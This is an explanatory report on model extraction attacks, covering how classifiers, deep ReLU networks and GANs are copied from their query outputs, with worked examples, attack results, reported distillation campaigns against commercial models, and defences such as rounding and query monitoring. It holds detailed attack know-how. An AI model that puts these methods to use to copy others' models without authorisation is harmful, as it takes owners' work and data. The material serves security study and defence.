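# Model extraction attacks on deep generative models, and how they differ from attacks on classifiers

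## What model extraction is and what generative models do

Model extraction, which many papers call model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model without seeing inside it. The attacker sends inputs to a model that somebody else runs, often through a paid web interface, and trains a second model on the outputs. Later work builds on the description in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), in which an attacker with black-box access can see a model's outputs but not its weights or training data, and tries to learn another model that closely approximates it.

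Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and much of the field still focuses on them. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. Attacks on generative models, which produce new images or text, came later. Hu and Pang (2021) describe *Stealing Machine Learning Models* as the first systematic study of extraction attacks on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a family of image generators.

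### The extraction loop

The model under attack is called the target model (also the victim or teacher), and the one the attacker trains is called the copy model (also the substitute, surrogate or student). The attacker picks some inputs, sends them to the target, and trains the copy on the inputs paired with the target's answers. If the copy still differs too much from the target, the attacker repeats these steps with more inputs, perhaps ones the copy handles poorly. Some attacks go through the steps only once, with a large batch of random inputs.

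A query is one input together with the model's answer. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, though Oliynyk and colleagues point out that this count ignores the complexity of the target model and the difficulty of its task.

An attacker needs inputs to send to the target model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, separates attackers who have the target's training data or a similar dataset from "data-free" attackers, who synthesise their inputs and use the target's answers to improve them. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), the attacker uses a separate image generator suited to the target's task, so a generative model can be the attacker's tool as well as the target.

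Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is also a standard engineering method called distillation, which companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Those doing the distilling commonly have the teacher's weights and original training data. Oliynyk and colleagues note that when the student gets only the outputs of a finished teacher, distillation and extraction use the same technique. The two then differ only in whether the use is authorised. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) applies the term "adversarial distillation" to systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another.

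### Why anyone would copy a model

The simplest motive for extraction is to avoid query fees. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote their paper, Google charged at least 50 US cents per 1,000 queries for models that its users offered to others. At that price, 50,000 queries cost 25 dollars, and a customer who expects to need millions of predictions saves money by copying the model first. Some providers also recovered the cost of training through later query fees, and extraction undermines that business model.

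A copy can also become a competing product. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), saying that the companies gained much shorter development times and lower spending on training.

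Other attackers want the copy to help them prepare further attacks. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call this reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. Someone who wants to get spam past a filter can study a copy, including its weights, for as long as they like and find messages that it lets through. If the copy is close enough, many of those messages will also get past the original.

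Extraction can also help an attacker learn about the training data. Membership inference, which decides whether a given record was in the training set, and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training examples, are often easier when the attacker has the model's weights. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, lists extraction as a step toward both evasion and gathering information about training data. With a generative model, the data may be the attacker's main target. Hu and Pang warn that an attacker who gets close enough to the distribution of a GAN's training set may in effect have stolen a valuable commercial dataset.

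### Labels and samples

A classifier is a function that maps an input, such as a photograph, to one of *K* labels or to *K* probabilities that add up to one. The same photograph normally gets the same answer, and that answer is right or wrong.

A generative model learns a distribution, $p_g$, meant to match the distribution $p_r$ of its training data, and each output is a sample from $p_g$. The simplest image generators turn a random vector *z*, the latent code, into a picture that resembles their training pictures. No picture is the correct output for a given *z*. Commercial services also take a written prompt, and language models continue a prompt with text. Hu and Pang note that the attacker gets only images, with no labels or probabilities to learn from.

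Three designs recur in research on copying image generators. They differ in how they learn the distribution and in what the owner keeps after training.

**GANs.** Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator *G* turns a latent code, drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$ such as a Gaussian, into an image *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from *G*. Training alternates between them: a step or more to make *D* better at telling the two sources apart, then a step that changes *G* so that *D* rates its images as more likely to be real. Each network minimises its own loss:

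$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log D(G(z))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues first defined the generator's task as minimising log(1 − *D(G(z))*). Early in training, however, *D* classifies nearly all of *G*'s samples as fake, so this expression is almost flat and provides only weak gradients for training *G*. They therefore suggested the second formula above, which has the same end point but gives stronger gradients at the start.

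Hu and Pang print the last term of $L_D$ as 1 − log *D(G(z))*, with a bracket in the wrong place, and Hu and Pang's preprint, *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (January 2021), has the same slip. A reader who implements the printed version will run into trouble. The discriminator can push that loss down without limit by sending *D(G(z))* towards zero. The formula for the best possible discriminator, which Hu and Pang give correctly a few lines later, follows only from the standard loss:

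$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Where training images are three times as dense as generated ones, $D^*$ is 3/4. If the generator matched the data perfectly, $D^*$ would be 1/2 everywhere and would carry no information. Real training doesn't reach a perfect match, so a good discriminator still contains information about where the generator differs from the data, since $D^*/(1-D^*)$ equals $p_r/p_g$. Only *G* is needed to make images, so owners usually discard *D* after training.

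**VAEs.** The variational autoencoder comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It also has two networks, but these work together. The encoder maps a training image *x* to a small cloud of latent codes *q(z|x)*, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. Training draws a code from the cloud, *z* = μ + σε with ε random noise, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from it. The two networks together maximise

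$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term rewards a good reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the difference between the encoder's distribution of codes for an image and a standard Gaussian *p(z)*. Without it, the encoder could place these distributions anywhere, and a code drawn at random from the Gaussian might fall in a region the decoder was never trained on. Generating a new image requires only the decoder and a random code, but an owner may well keep the encoder for other uses, such as compressing or analysing existing images.

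**Diffusion models.** These learn to remove noise. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, each training step takes an image $x_0$, picks a noise level *t* between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* grows, so the picture is almost intact at the first noise level and almost pure noise at the last. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy picture and the level and predicts the noise, and its loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times, removing a little noise at each step and adding a little fresh noise back at every step except the last. The final picture therefore depends on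 the fresh noise as well as the starting noise, whereas in a basic GAN the starting vector alone determines it. The process that adds noise during training is fixed, so the denoising network is the only one trained and there is no second network to discard.

All of these models give their users images. An attacker who collects enough images can train a copy with whatever design is convenient, and Hu and Pang's basic attack assumes no knowledge of the target's architecture.

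### What the attacker may hold

Hu and Pang classify attackers by which of four parts of a GAN they can access. An attacker may have access to several at once.

- Released outputs. The owner has published a batch of generated images and the attacker cannot ask for more. How good the copy gets depends largely on the size of the batch.
- Chosen latent codes. The attacker knows or guesses the distribution of *z* and queries the generator at will. With a commercial image or text service, prompts take the place of latent codes.
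- Part of the training data. Hu and Pang give their stronger attacker 10 per cent of it.
- The discriminator, which can help the attacker pick out the generated images that lie closest to the real data.

The first two are realistic against any public service. An attacker could plausibly have part of the training data if the owner trained on pictures from the open web. Access to the discriminator is unlikely, and Hu and Pang acknowledge in their preprint that owners generally remove it before deployment. An intruder who reached the discriminator could probably also reach the generator stored next to it, so attacks that need the discriminator are best read as a worst case.

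For classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues use a different list of factors: how close the attacker's data is to the original training data, whether the target returns labels, probabilities or explanations, and whether the attacker knows the architecture. They add a factor that earlier work overlooked, which is whether the copy starts from a model already trained on similar data. They argue that two attacks should be compared only if both attackers know the same things. Few results meet that standard, since the largest group they found with matching assumptions had at most 11 papers. The same problem applies to generators, where a copy made from published images alone is not directly comparable to one made with a tenth of the training data, even when both are measured with the same score.

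### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Nobody can mark a generated face right or wrong, so researchers compare whole sets of images. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Both sets of images go through Inception-v3, a ready-made image classifier. One of its late layers gives 2,048 numbers per image, which serve as a description of what is in the picture. For each set one then computes the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. Treating both sets as Gaussian, the distance is

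$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower means more alike.

With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. For example, if the feature is brightness, the training images might have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the target generator's images mean 11 and standard deviation 1. The first term is then (10 − 11)² = 1 and the second is (2 − 1)² = 1. The FID is 2, half of it because the generated images are too bright on average and half because their brightness varies too little. The formula in Hu and Pang's preprint omits the square on the first term, so means of 10 and 12 would give a first term of 2 instead of 4.

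Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and other distortions, and FID rose steadily as the damage increased. But FID compares only the mean and covariance, so it can miss other differences between two sets of images. For example, if half the training images have brightness 8 and half have 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is at distance zero from that set, even though many of its values are near 10 and none of the training images are. The score also depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues' diffusion model scored 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, when they compared its output with the training images, and 5.24 when they compared it with the test images.

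### Fidelity and accuracy

A thief wants a copy that does the job well. Somebody preparing another attack wants a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target. Jagielski and colleagues turned this difference into two measures for classifiers. Oliynyk and colleagues define both as shares of a test set. With *f* the target, $\hat f$ the copy, and *N* test inputs $x_i$ whose true labels are $y_i$:

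$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat f(x_i)=y_i\}}{N} \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\}}{N}$$

Here, # is the number of test inputs for which the equation in brackets holds. If the target labels 90 of 100 test photographs correctly, a copy that repeats every answer, including the ten errors, has 100 per cent fidelity and 90 per cent accuracy. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100 per cent accuracy but only 90 per cent fidelity. Whenever the target makes errors on the test inputs, no copy can score 100 per cent on both measures.

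Jagielski and colleagues use the term "functionally equivalent extraction" for perfect fidelity on every possible input. Even this does not determine the target's exact weights. In a common kind of network, doubling the weights and bias going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so an attacker can't tell from the answers alone which version the owner has.

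A generator's images have no true labels to check against, so Hu and Pang measured both fidelity and accuracy with FID, a distance between image distributions. Fidelity is FID($p_c$, $p_g$), where $p_c$ is the distribution of the copy's images and $p_g$ is the distribution of the target generator's images. Accuracy is FID($p_c$, $p_r$), where $p_r$ is the distribution of the target's training data.

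The brightness example shows that two copies can have the same fidelity but different accuracy. One copy produces images with mean 12 and standard deviation 1, another with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Both are at distance 1 from the target generator. The first is at distance 5 from the training data, while the second is at distance 1, closer than the target itself, at 2, because its error happened to move it toward the training data. An attacker who holds only the target's outputs cannot tell which kind of copy they have, because measuring the distance to the training data requires that data. In keeping with this limit, Hu and Pang report accuracy at whichever stage of training gave the best fidelity. A perfect copy of the generator would be at distance 0 from the target and as far from the training data as the target is.

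Fidelity is also a looser requirement for generators than for classifiers, because a copied generator has to match the target's distribution of outputs rather than its output for each input. Suppose a copy turns each input code *z* into the picture the target makes from −*z*. The two models produce different pictures for almost every code, but if the codes are drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, their output distributions are identical, so the distance between them is zero.

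Hu and Pang swapped the meanings of "accuracy" and "fidelity" between their January 2021 preprint and the paper published that December, so reading their numbers correctly depends on knowing which version they come from. For example, the same score of 1.02 for one copy of a face generator is called "accuracy" in the preprint and "fidelity" in the published paper. The rest of this report uses the published paper's terms, with "distance" added as a reminder that lower is better.

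| Quantity | Preprint, January 2021 | Published paper, December 2021 | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID($p_c$, $p_g$): copy to target generator | accuracy | fidelity | fidelity distance |
| FID($p_c$, $p_r$): copy to training data | fidelity | accuracy | accuracy distance |

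## Copying a classifier from its answers

An attacker can recover the simplest classifiers exactly with school algebra. Logistic regression, for example, sorts inputs into two categories and gives a probability with each answer. It has one weight for each of its *d* input features and one constant, β, so an attacker who knows the type of model has *d* + 1 unknowns to find.

### Solving for the weights

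The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and β, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

Anyone who sees *p* can reverse the last step and get the total back:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

The attacker chose *x*, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, as long as no equation follows from the others.

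Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, $x_1$, and debt, $x_2$, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. Three queries reveal all three numbers:

| Query ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1$ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2$ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

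Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions for a range of datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, whereas the GAN attack in the next section uses 50,000 images. The copies' probabilities differed from the targets' by less than a billionth. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the size of the training set, so a customer could have a service train a model on a huge dataset and then copy it for a few cents.

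With more than two categories, each answer contains several probabilities and the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker searches numerically for weights that reproduce the answers. For multi-class regressions, Tramèr and colleagues needed at most about one query per unknown. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, they needed 11,125 queries to make a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test data. Such a search can get stuck on weights that fit the answers imperfectly. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes that the inputs need not be realistic, since the attacker uses them only to set up equations.

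Decision trees need a different method. A tree sorts each input into a leaf through a series of simple tests, and every input in the same leaf gets the same probability, so there is no smooth formula to invert. Tramèr and colleagues identified the leaf from the returned label and probability, then varied one feature at a time to find the threshold where the answer changed. They set up a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves on the commercial service BigML and recovered it exactly with 1,150 queries from another account.

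### When the service returns only labels

If the lender's service answers only "approve" or "refuse", the attacker has no probability to invert but can still search for the line where the answer changes. On that line the total 2$x_1$ − $x_2$ + 0.5 is zero, so $x_2$ = 2$x_1$ + 0.5. The service approves (0, 0) and refuses (0, 3). The attacker queries the midpoint, (0, 1.5), keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. After twelve queries, the attacker knows the crossing at $x_2$ = 0.5 to within a thousandth. A second search elsewhere gives a second point, which is enough to determine the line.

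An attacker who sees only labels can learn no more than the line that separates them. Weights of 4 and −2 with a constant of 1 give the same line and labels as the lender's model, so the copy matches the lender's decisions but not its probabilities.

Lowd and Meek published an attack of this kind in 2005. When Tramèr and colleagues tried it on their logistic regressions, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. They needed fewer queries when they trained the copy in rounds. They first trained a rough copy on random inputs, then queried the target on new inputs where the copy was least certain, which lie along the copy's decision boundary, and trained it again. With 827 queries on average, the copies matched their targets on more than 99 per cent of inputs.

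Querying near the decision boundary helped much less with neural networks, where it was little better than querying at random. These boundaries curve, so a few well-placed points do not determine them. Copying a network from its labels took an average of 108,200 queries to reach 99.16 per cent agreement on test data.

### Training a substitute

Networks that recognise photographs have millions of parameters, so most attackers don't try to recover the weights and instead train a substitute that behaves like the target. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017) to find images that would fool the target. They repeatedly altered their query images to probe the substitute's decision boundary, used the target to label the altered images, and retrained the substitute on them. Tramèr and colleagues, who worked at the same time, report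 that these substitutes agreed with their targets on only about 80 per cent of inputs, but that images altered to fool the substitute usually fooled the target too.

An attacker also needs images to send to the target. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz queried their targets with photographs unrelated to the target's task, and trained a second system to pick the most useful ones. With this method, the attacker doesn't need to know what the target was trained on, but tends to learn less from an unrelated photograph than from a relevant one.

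Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured how much such choices matter. They ran 180 versions of the attack against each of three targets. Each target sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes and returns only a label. One was a small network, SimpleNet. The other two were ResNet-34s, a larger design, one trained from random weights and the other from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

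The 180 versions come from combining three network designs for the copy, three sources of images, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing or altering the images. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself, from a similar but harder collection called CINIC-10, and from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.

### Correct answers and errors

Even the best-equipped attacker, with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and the target's own network design, copied the target's correct answers far better than its errors:

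| Target | Target's accuracy | Correct answers the copy repeated | Errors the copy repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, random start | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet start | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

In the middle row, the target made 639 errors on 10,000 test photographs. The copy repeated 135 of them, gave the right answer in 452 cases, and made a different error in the other 52. Its accuracy was 96.67 per cent, three points above the target's, because the copy had started from ImageNet weights and the target had not. The copy would be useful to a thief who wanted an accurate classifier, but less so to someone studying the target's weaknesses, since most of them are missing from it.

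A likely reason is that the queries came from the same collection the target was trained on. A network makes few errors on its own training images, so the target's answers contained few errors for the copy to learn. Other figures in *Attackers Can Do Better* fit this explanation. A copy of the same target with a smaller design, ResNet-18, repeated 30 per cent of the target's errors when trained on CIFAR-10 images and 43 per cent when trained on CINIC-10. But the CINIC-10 copy was also less accurate, and a copy that makes more errors will match more of the target's errors by chance.

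Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies, so more accurate targets are easier to copy. This is more a tendency than a strict limit, since one of their copies agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95 per cent of test photographs, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy.

Agreement also depends on which inputs the attacker tests. A ResNet-18 copy trained on 45,000 Stable Diffusion pictures agreed with the randomly initialised ResNet-34 on 93 per cent of new pictures from the same source, but on only 77 per cent of real test photographs. An attacker without real photographs would have thought the copy much better than it was. With the harder CINIC-10 images, the attacker would instead have underestimated how well copies did on the test photographs.

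High agreement on ordinary photographs is also weak evidence that the copy's decision boundary closely matches the target's. Oliynyk and colleagues' survey lists a separate measure for this, transferability, the share of images altered to fool the copy that also fool the target. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports transferability between 0 and 16 per cent, but suggests that its method may have made alterations too small to carry over. The low figure may therefore reflect the method as much as the copies.

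With 10,000 Stable Diffusion pictures, choosing images by the copy's uncertainty raised its agreement with the same ResNet-34 from 73 to 79 per cent. At 1,000 or 5,000 queries, this sometimes made the copy worse, probably because the first copy was too inaccurate for its uncertainty to identify useful images. Most earlier attacks without real images used millions of queries.

### Query images from a diffusion service

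Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, relied much more heavily on generated images. They prompted Stable Diffusion with phrases like "a photo of a church", one for each class, and collected 200,000 pictures per dataset. They first trained the copy using the class name in each prompt as the correct label, which required no queries to the target. Then they sent the target a small selection of the pictures and continued training on the labels it returned.

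On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 queries, the copy reached 81.5 per cent accuracy, compared with the target's 93.9 per cent. The best earlier method tested, which has to use queries to train its own image generator, reached 12.6 per cent with the same number of queries, barely above guessing. The paper's text also gives 87 per cent for 5,000 queries, but the results table and the 84 per cent reported for 10,000 queries support the lower figure.

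But the copy had already reached 80.6 per cent before the attacker sent any queries. The target's 5,000 answers added about one point, and without the first stage of training the copy reached only 47.9 per cent. Most of the copy's accuracy therefore came from the diffusion model and the class names. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy and not fidelity, so their figures do not show how closely the copy imitates the target. The experiment mainly shows that an attacker may hardly need the target for everyday categories such as cats and trucks. A classifier with unusual or secret categories would be harder to replace this way, because the attacker could not describe them in a prompt.

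### Recovering the weights of a deep network

Cryptographers have returned to exact recovery, this time for deep networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input changes steadily, the network's raw output therefore rises or falls at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, when the rate jumps. An input at which exactly one neuron switches is called a critical point.

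If a neuron computes max(0, 2$x_1$ − $x_2$ + 0.5) and the next layer multiplies its output by 3, then when the neuron switches on, the slope of the network's output changes by 6 in the $x_1$ direction and by −3 in the $x_2$ direction. An attacker who measures these two changes learns that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, and the location of the critical point then gives the constant on the same scale. The factor of 3 doesn't matter, because the attacker can adjust the outgoing weight to compensate.

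Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, built a full attack on this idea:

1. Search along random lines through the input space for critical points. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes this as a binary search for places where the output stops being linear.
2. Measure the jump in slope at each critical point, which gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign.
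3. Work out the sign. This is harder than it sounds, because max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*) bend at the same place and differ only by the straight-line term *z*. The bend alone does not show on which side the neuron is active.
4. Remove the recovered layer from the calculation and repeat the procedure on the next one.

Deeper layers are harder to extract because the attacker cannot set their inputs directly. If a neuron in the previous layer is off at some critical point, it outputs zero, so the weight attached to it has no visible effect there. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to collect many critical points, group those belonging to the same neuron, and combine the weights recovered from each.

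In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reduced the running time to a polynomial in the network's size. Their method also works on convolutional networks, but not on networks with smooth neurons such as sigmoids, which have no critical points.

All of this requires the network's raw numerical output. When a service returns only labels, the attacker can still trace the decision boundary, which in a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. The boundary bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, follows it until it bends, and measures its direction on both sides of the bend. Bends caused by the same first-layer neuron lie on one flat surface, which gives the neuron's weights, up to sign. The attacker can then apply the same method to the second layer.

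*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters, but its running time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a method that runs in polynomial time.

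Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a gap in that result. The method assumes the attacker can detect every neuron switching on or off. In trained networks some neurons are almost always on, and the number of queries needed to detect one switching off grows exponentially with depth. Leaving these neurons out spoils the recovery of every later layer. They instead infer such a neuron's weights from its effect on the next layer, where switching is easier to detect.

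In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo completed the attack on trained networks with *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, which determines the neurons' signs efficiently. A neuron's weights influence the direction of the decision boundary only while the neuron is on. So the attacker compares the neuron's weights with the boundary's direction on both sides of about 50 bends, and treats the side where the match varies more as the active one. In a test with noise-free measurements, this method recovered 506 of 510 signs correctly, against 337 for the earlier method on the same data. *Normal Alignment* (2026), from the same month, also uses the boundary's directions and reports recovering all signs in polynomial time.

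Ito and colleagues attacked four networks that classify handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They recovered every neuron except those that are never or almost never active. The copies gave the same labels as the targets on 98.5 to 100 per cent of inputs, though these inputs were random noise, not digits or clothes. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had recently added a complete demonstration of their own, but on a network whose weights were chosen rather than learned, which makes the signs much easier to find.

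The attack is still too expensive to threaten a commercial service. Copying the networks with four hidden layers, which have some 13,500 parameters, took about 5 billion queries, and copying those with six took more than 100 billion. At the 50 cents per 1,000 queries that Google charged in 2016, even the four-layer attack would cost over $2.6 million. The attacker must also know the network's layout and be able to submit very high-precision inputs, which a service that accepts ordinary image files does not allow.

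### Defences and how attackers get round them

The obvious defence is to return labels without probabilities, but how much this helps depends on the attacker's images. Oliynyk and colleagues list results by Atli and colleagues, who used 100,000 unrelated photographs and reached 88.2 per cent accuracy with probabilities but only 53.6 per cent with labels alone. Shi and colleagues used generated pictures that suited the task, and their accuracy fell less, from 88.8 to 81.5 per cent. The copies in *Attackers Can Do Better* that reached over 90 per cent agreement were trained on labels alone.

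A service that needs to give probabilities can round them. Rounded to two decimals, the lender's three answers become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The attacker's equations then give weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. The weights and constant are slightly off, but the decision boundary, $x_2$ = 1.99$x_1$ + 0.5, is almost exactly right. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with multi-class regressions, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, and rounding to two or three weakened it but left it far more effective than one that used labels alone.

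Adding noise to the probabilities has a similar limit. If the noise leaves the most probable label unchanged, the defence is no better than returning only labels, because the attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. If the noise changes labels, honest customers get wrong answers. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1 per cent of labels, and in most cases the copies' performance fell by no more than 1 per cent.

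Differential privacy limits how much a model reveals about any single training record, but it does not necessarily keep the model's weights secret. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. This method is perfectly private, but equation solving still recovers the weights.

Other defences flag suspicious customers. PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each new query lies from the customer's earlier queries that received the same label. For ordinary customers, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. When an attacker makes new inputs by altering old ones in regular steps, the distances depart from that curve and PRADA raises an alarm.

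Such a monitor has little to detect if an attacker sends ordinary photographs, and even less if the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a monitor should not flag the images they used, because honest customers send similar ones and would suffer from false alarms. They did not test this by running a monitor against their attacks. The cryptanalytic attacks should be much easier to notice, since they send billions of queries, many of them nearly identical.

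## Copying a GAN from 50,000 of its images

Hu and Pang copied a GAN by collecting 50,000 of its images and training a new GAN on them as if they were photographs. This took far fewer queries than recovering a deep classifier's weights from its labels.

The new GAN has its own discriminator, which learns to tell the target's pictures from the copy's, whereas the original discriminator learned to tell photographs from the target's pictures. Training with the new discriminator pushes the copy's distribution $p_c$ toward the target generator's distribution $p_g$.

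An attacker who queries a generator directly knows which latent code produced which picture, and could try to train a copy that gives the same picture for the same code. Hu and Pang's attack does not use these pairs, so it works just as well on pictures that the owner has published without the codes. The copy's codes can also differ in length from the target's. Of the two designs in the experiments, one takes codes of 512 numbers and the other takes codes of 256.

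### Eight copies

The design with 512 numbers, Progressive GAN (PGGAN), starts training on tiny pictures and gradually adds layers for finer detail. It was the first GAN to produce realistic faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The other design, Spectral Normalization GAN (SNGAN), keeps training stable by limiting how sharply the discriminator's output can change when a picture changes slightly.

Hu and Pang trained each design on CelebA (202,599 photographs of faces) and on LSUN-Church (126,277 photographs of churches), all shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They copied each of the four targets twice, once with each design, using 50,000 of its images each time. The distances in the table are FID scores, so lower is better.

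| Images | Target | Copy | Target to training data | Fidelity distance (copy to target) | Accuracy distance (copy to training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | PGGAN | PGGAN | 3.40 | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| CelebA | PGGAN | SNGAN | 3.40 | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| CelebA | SNGAN | PGGAN | 7.60 | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| CelebA | SNGAN | SNGAN | 7.60 | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| Church | PGGAN | PGGAN | 5.88 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
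| Church | PGGAN | SNGAN | 5.88 | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| Church | SNGAN | PGGAN | 12.72 | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| Church | SNGAN | SNGAN | 12.72 | 8.76 | 30.04 |

The copy's design mattered more for fidelity than the target's. All PGGAN copies came within 2.21 of their targets, while SNGAN copies were at least 4.49 away. Each PGGAN copy was also much closer to its target than the target was to its own training data, even though the CelebA targets had trained on four times as many images as the copies. Hu and Pang attribute this to the generator being a fixed function of its latent code, which makes it easier to imitate than the process that produces real photographs.

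They call an FID of 1.02 a perfect extraction, which is too strong. FID is estimated from samples, so even two batches from the same generator would score slightly above zero. Without the score for two such batches, it is unclear how much of the 1.02 reflects a real difference between the models.

Hu and Pang consider an SNGAN copying a PGGAN the most realistic case, since an attacker will often have a weaker design than the owner. On CelebA, this copy's distance from the real photographs was 9.29, compared with 7.60 for an SNGAN they trained directly on all 202,599 photographs. An attacker with no photographs therefore came fairly close to what the same design achieves with the full dataset.

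The attacker does not need to know how the owner draws latent codes either. The PGGAN target was trained on Gaussian latent codes. When Hu and Pang queried it with codes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the copy's fidelity distance was 0.98, compared with 1.02 for Gaussian codes. The results are probably close because PGGAN's published implementation rescales every latent code to the same length before using it, which removes most of the difference between the two distributions.

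These results cover two designs at low resolution. A face at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 256 times as many pixels as the images in the table, and copying a generator of such faces could take quite a different number of images. The distances also depend on Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise everyday objects and animals, so a misplaced eye that a person would notice at once may barely change them.

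### How the errors add up

The copy inherits the target's errors and adds its own. The two sets of errors can partly cancel or reinforce each other, but the combined error is bounded.

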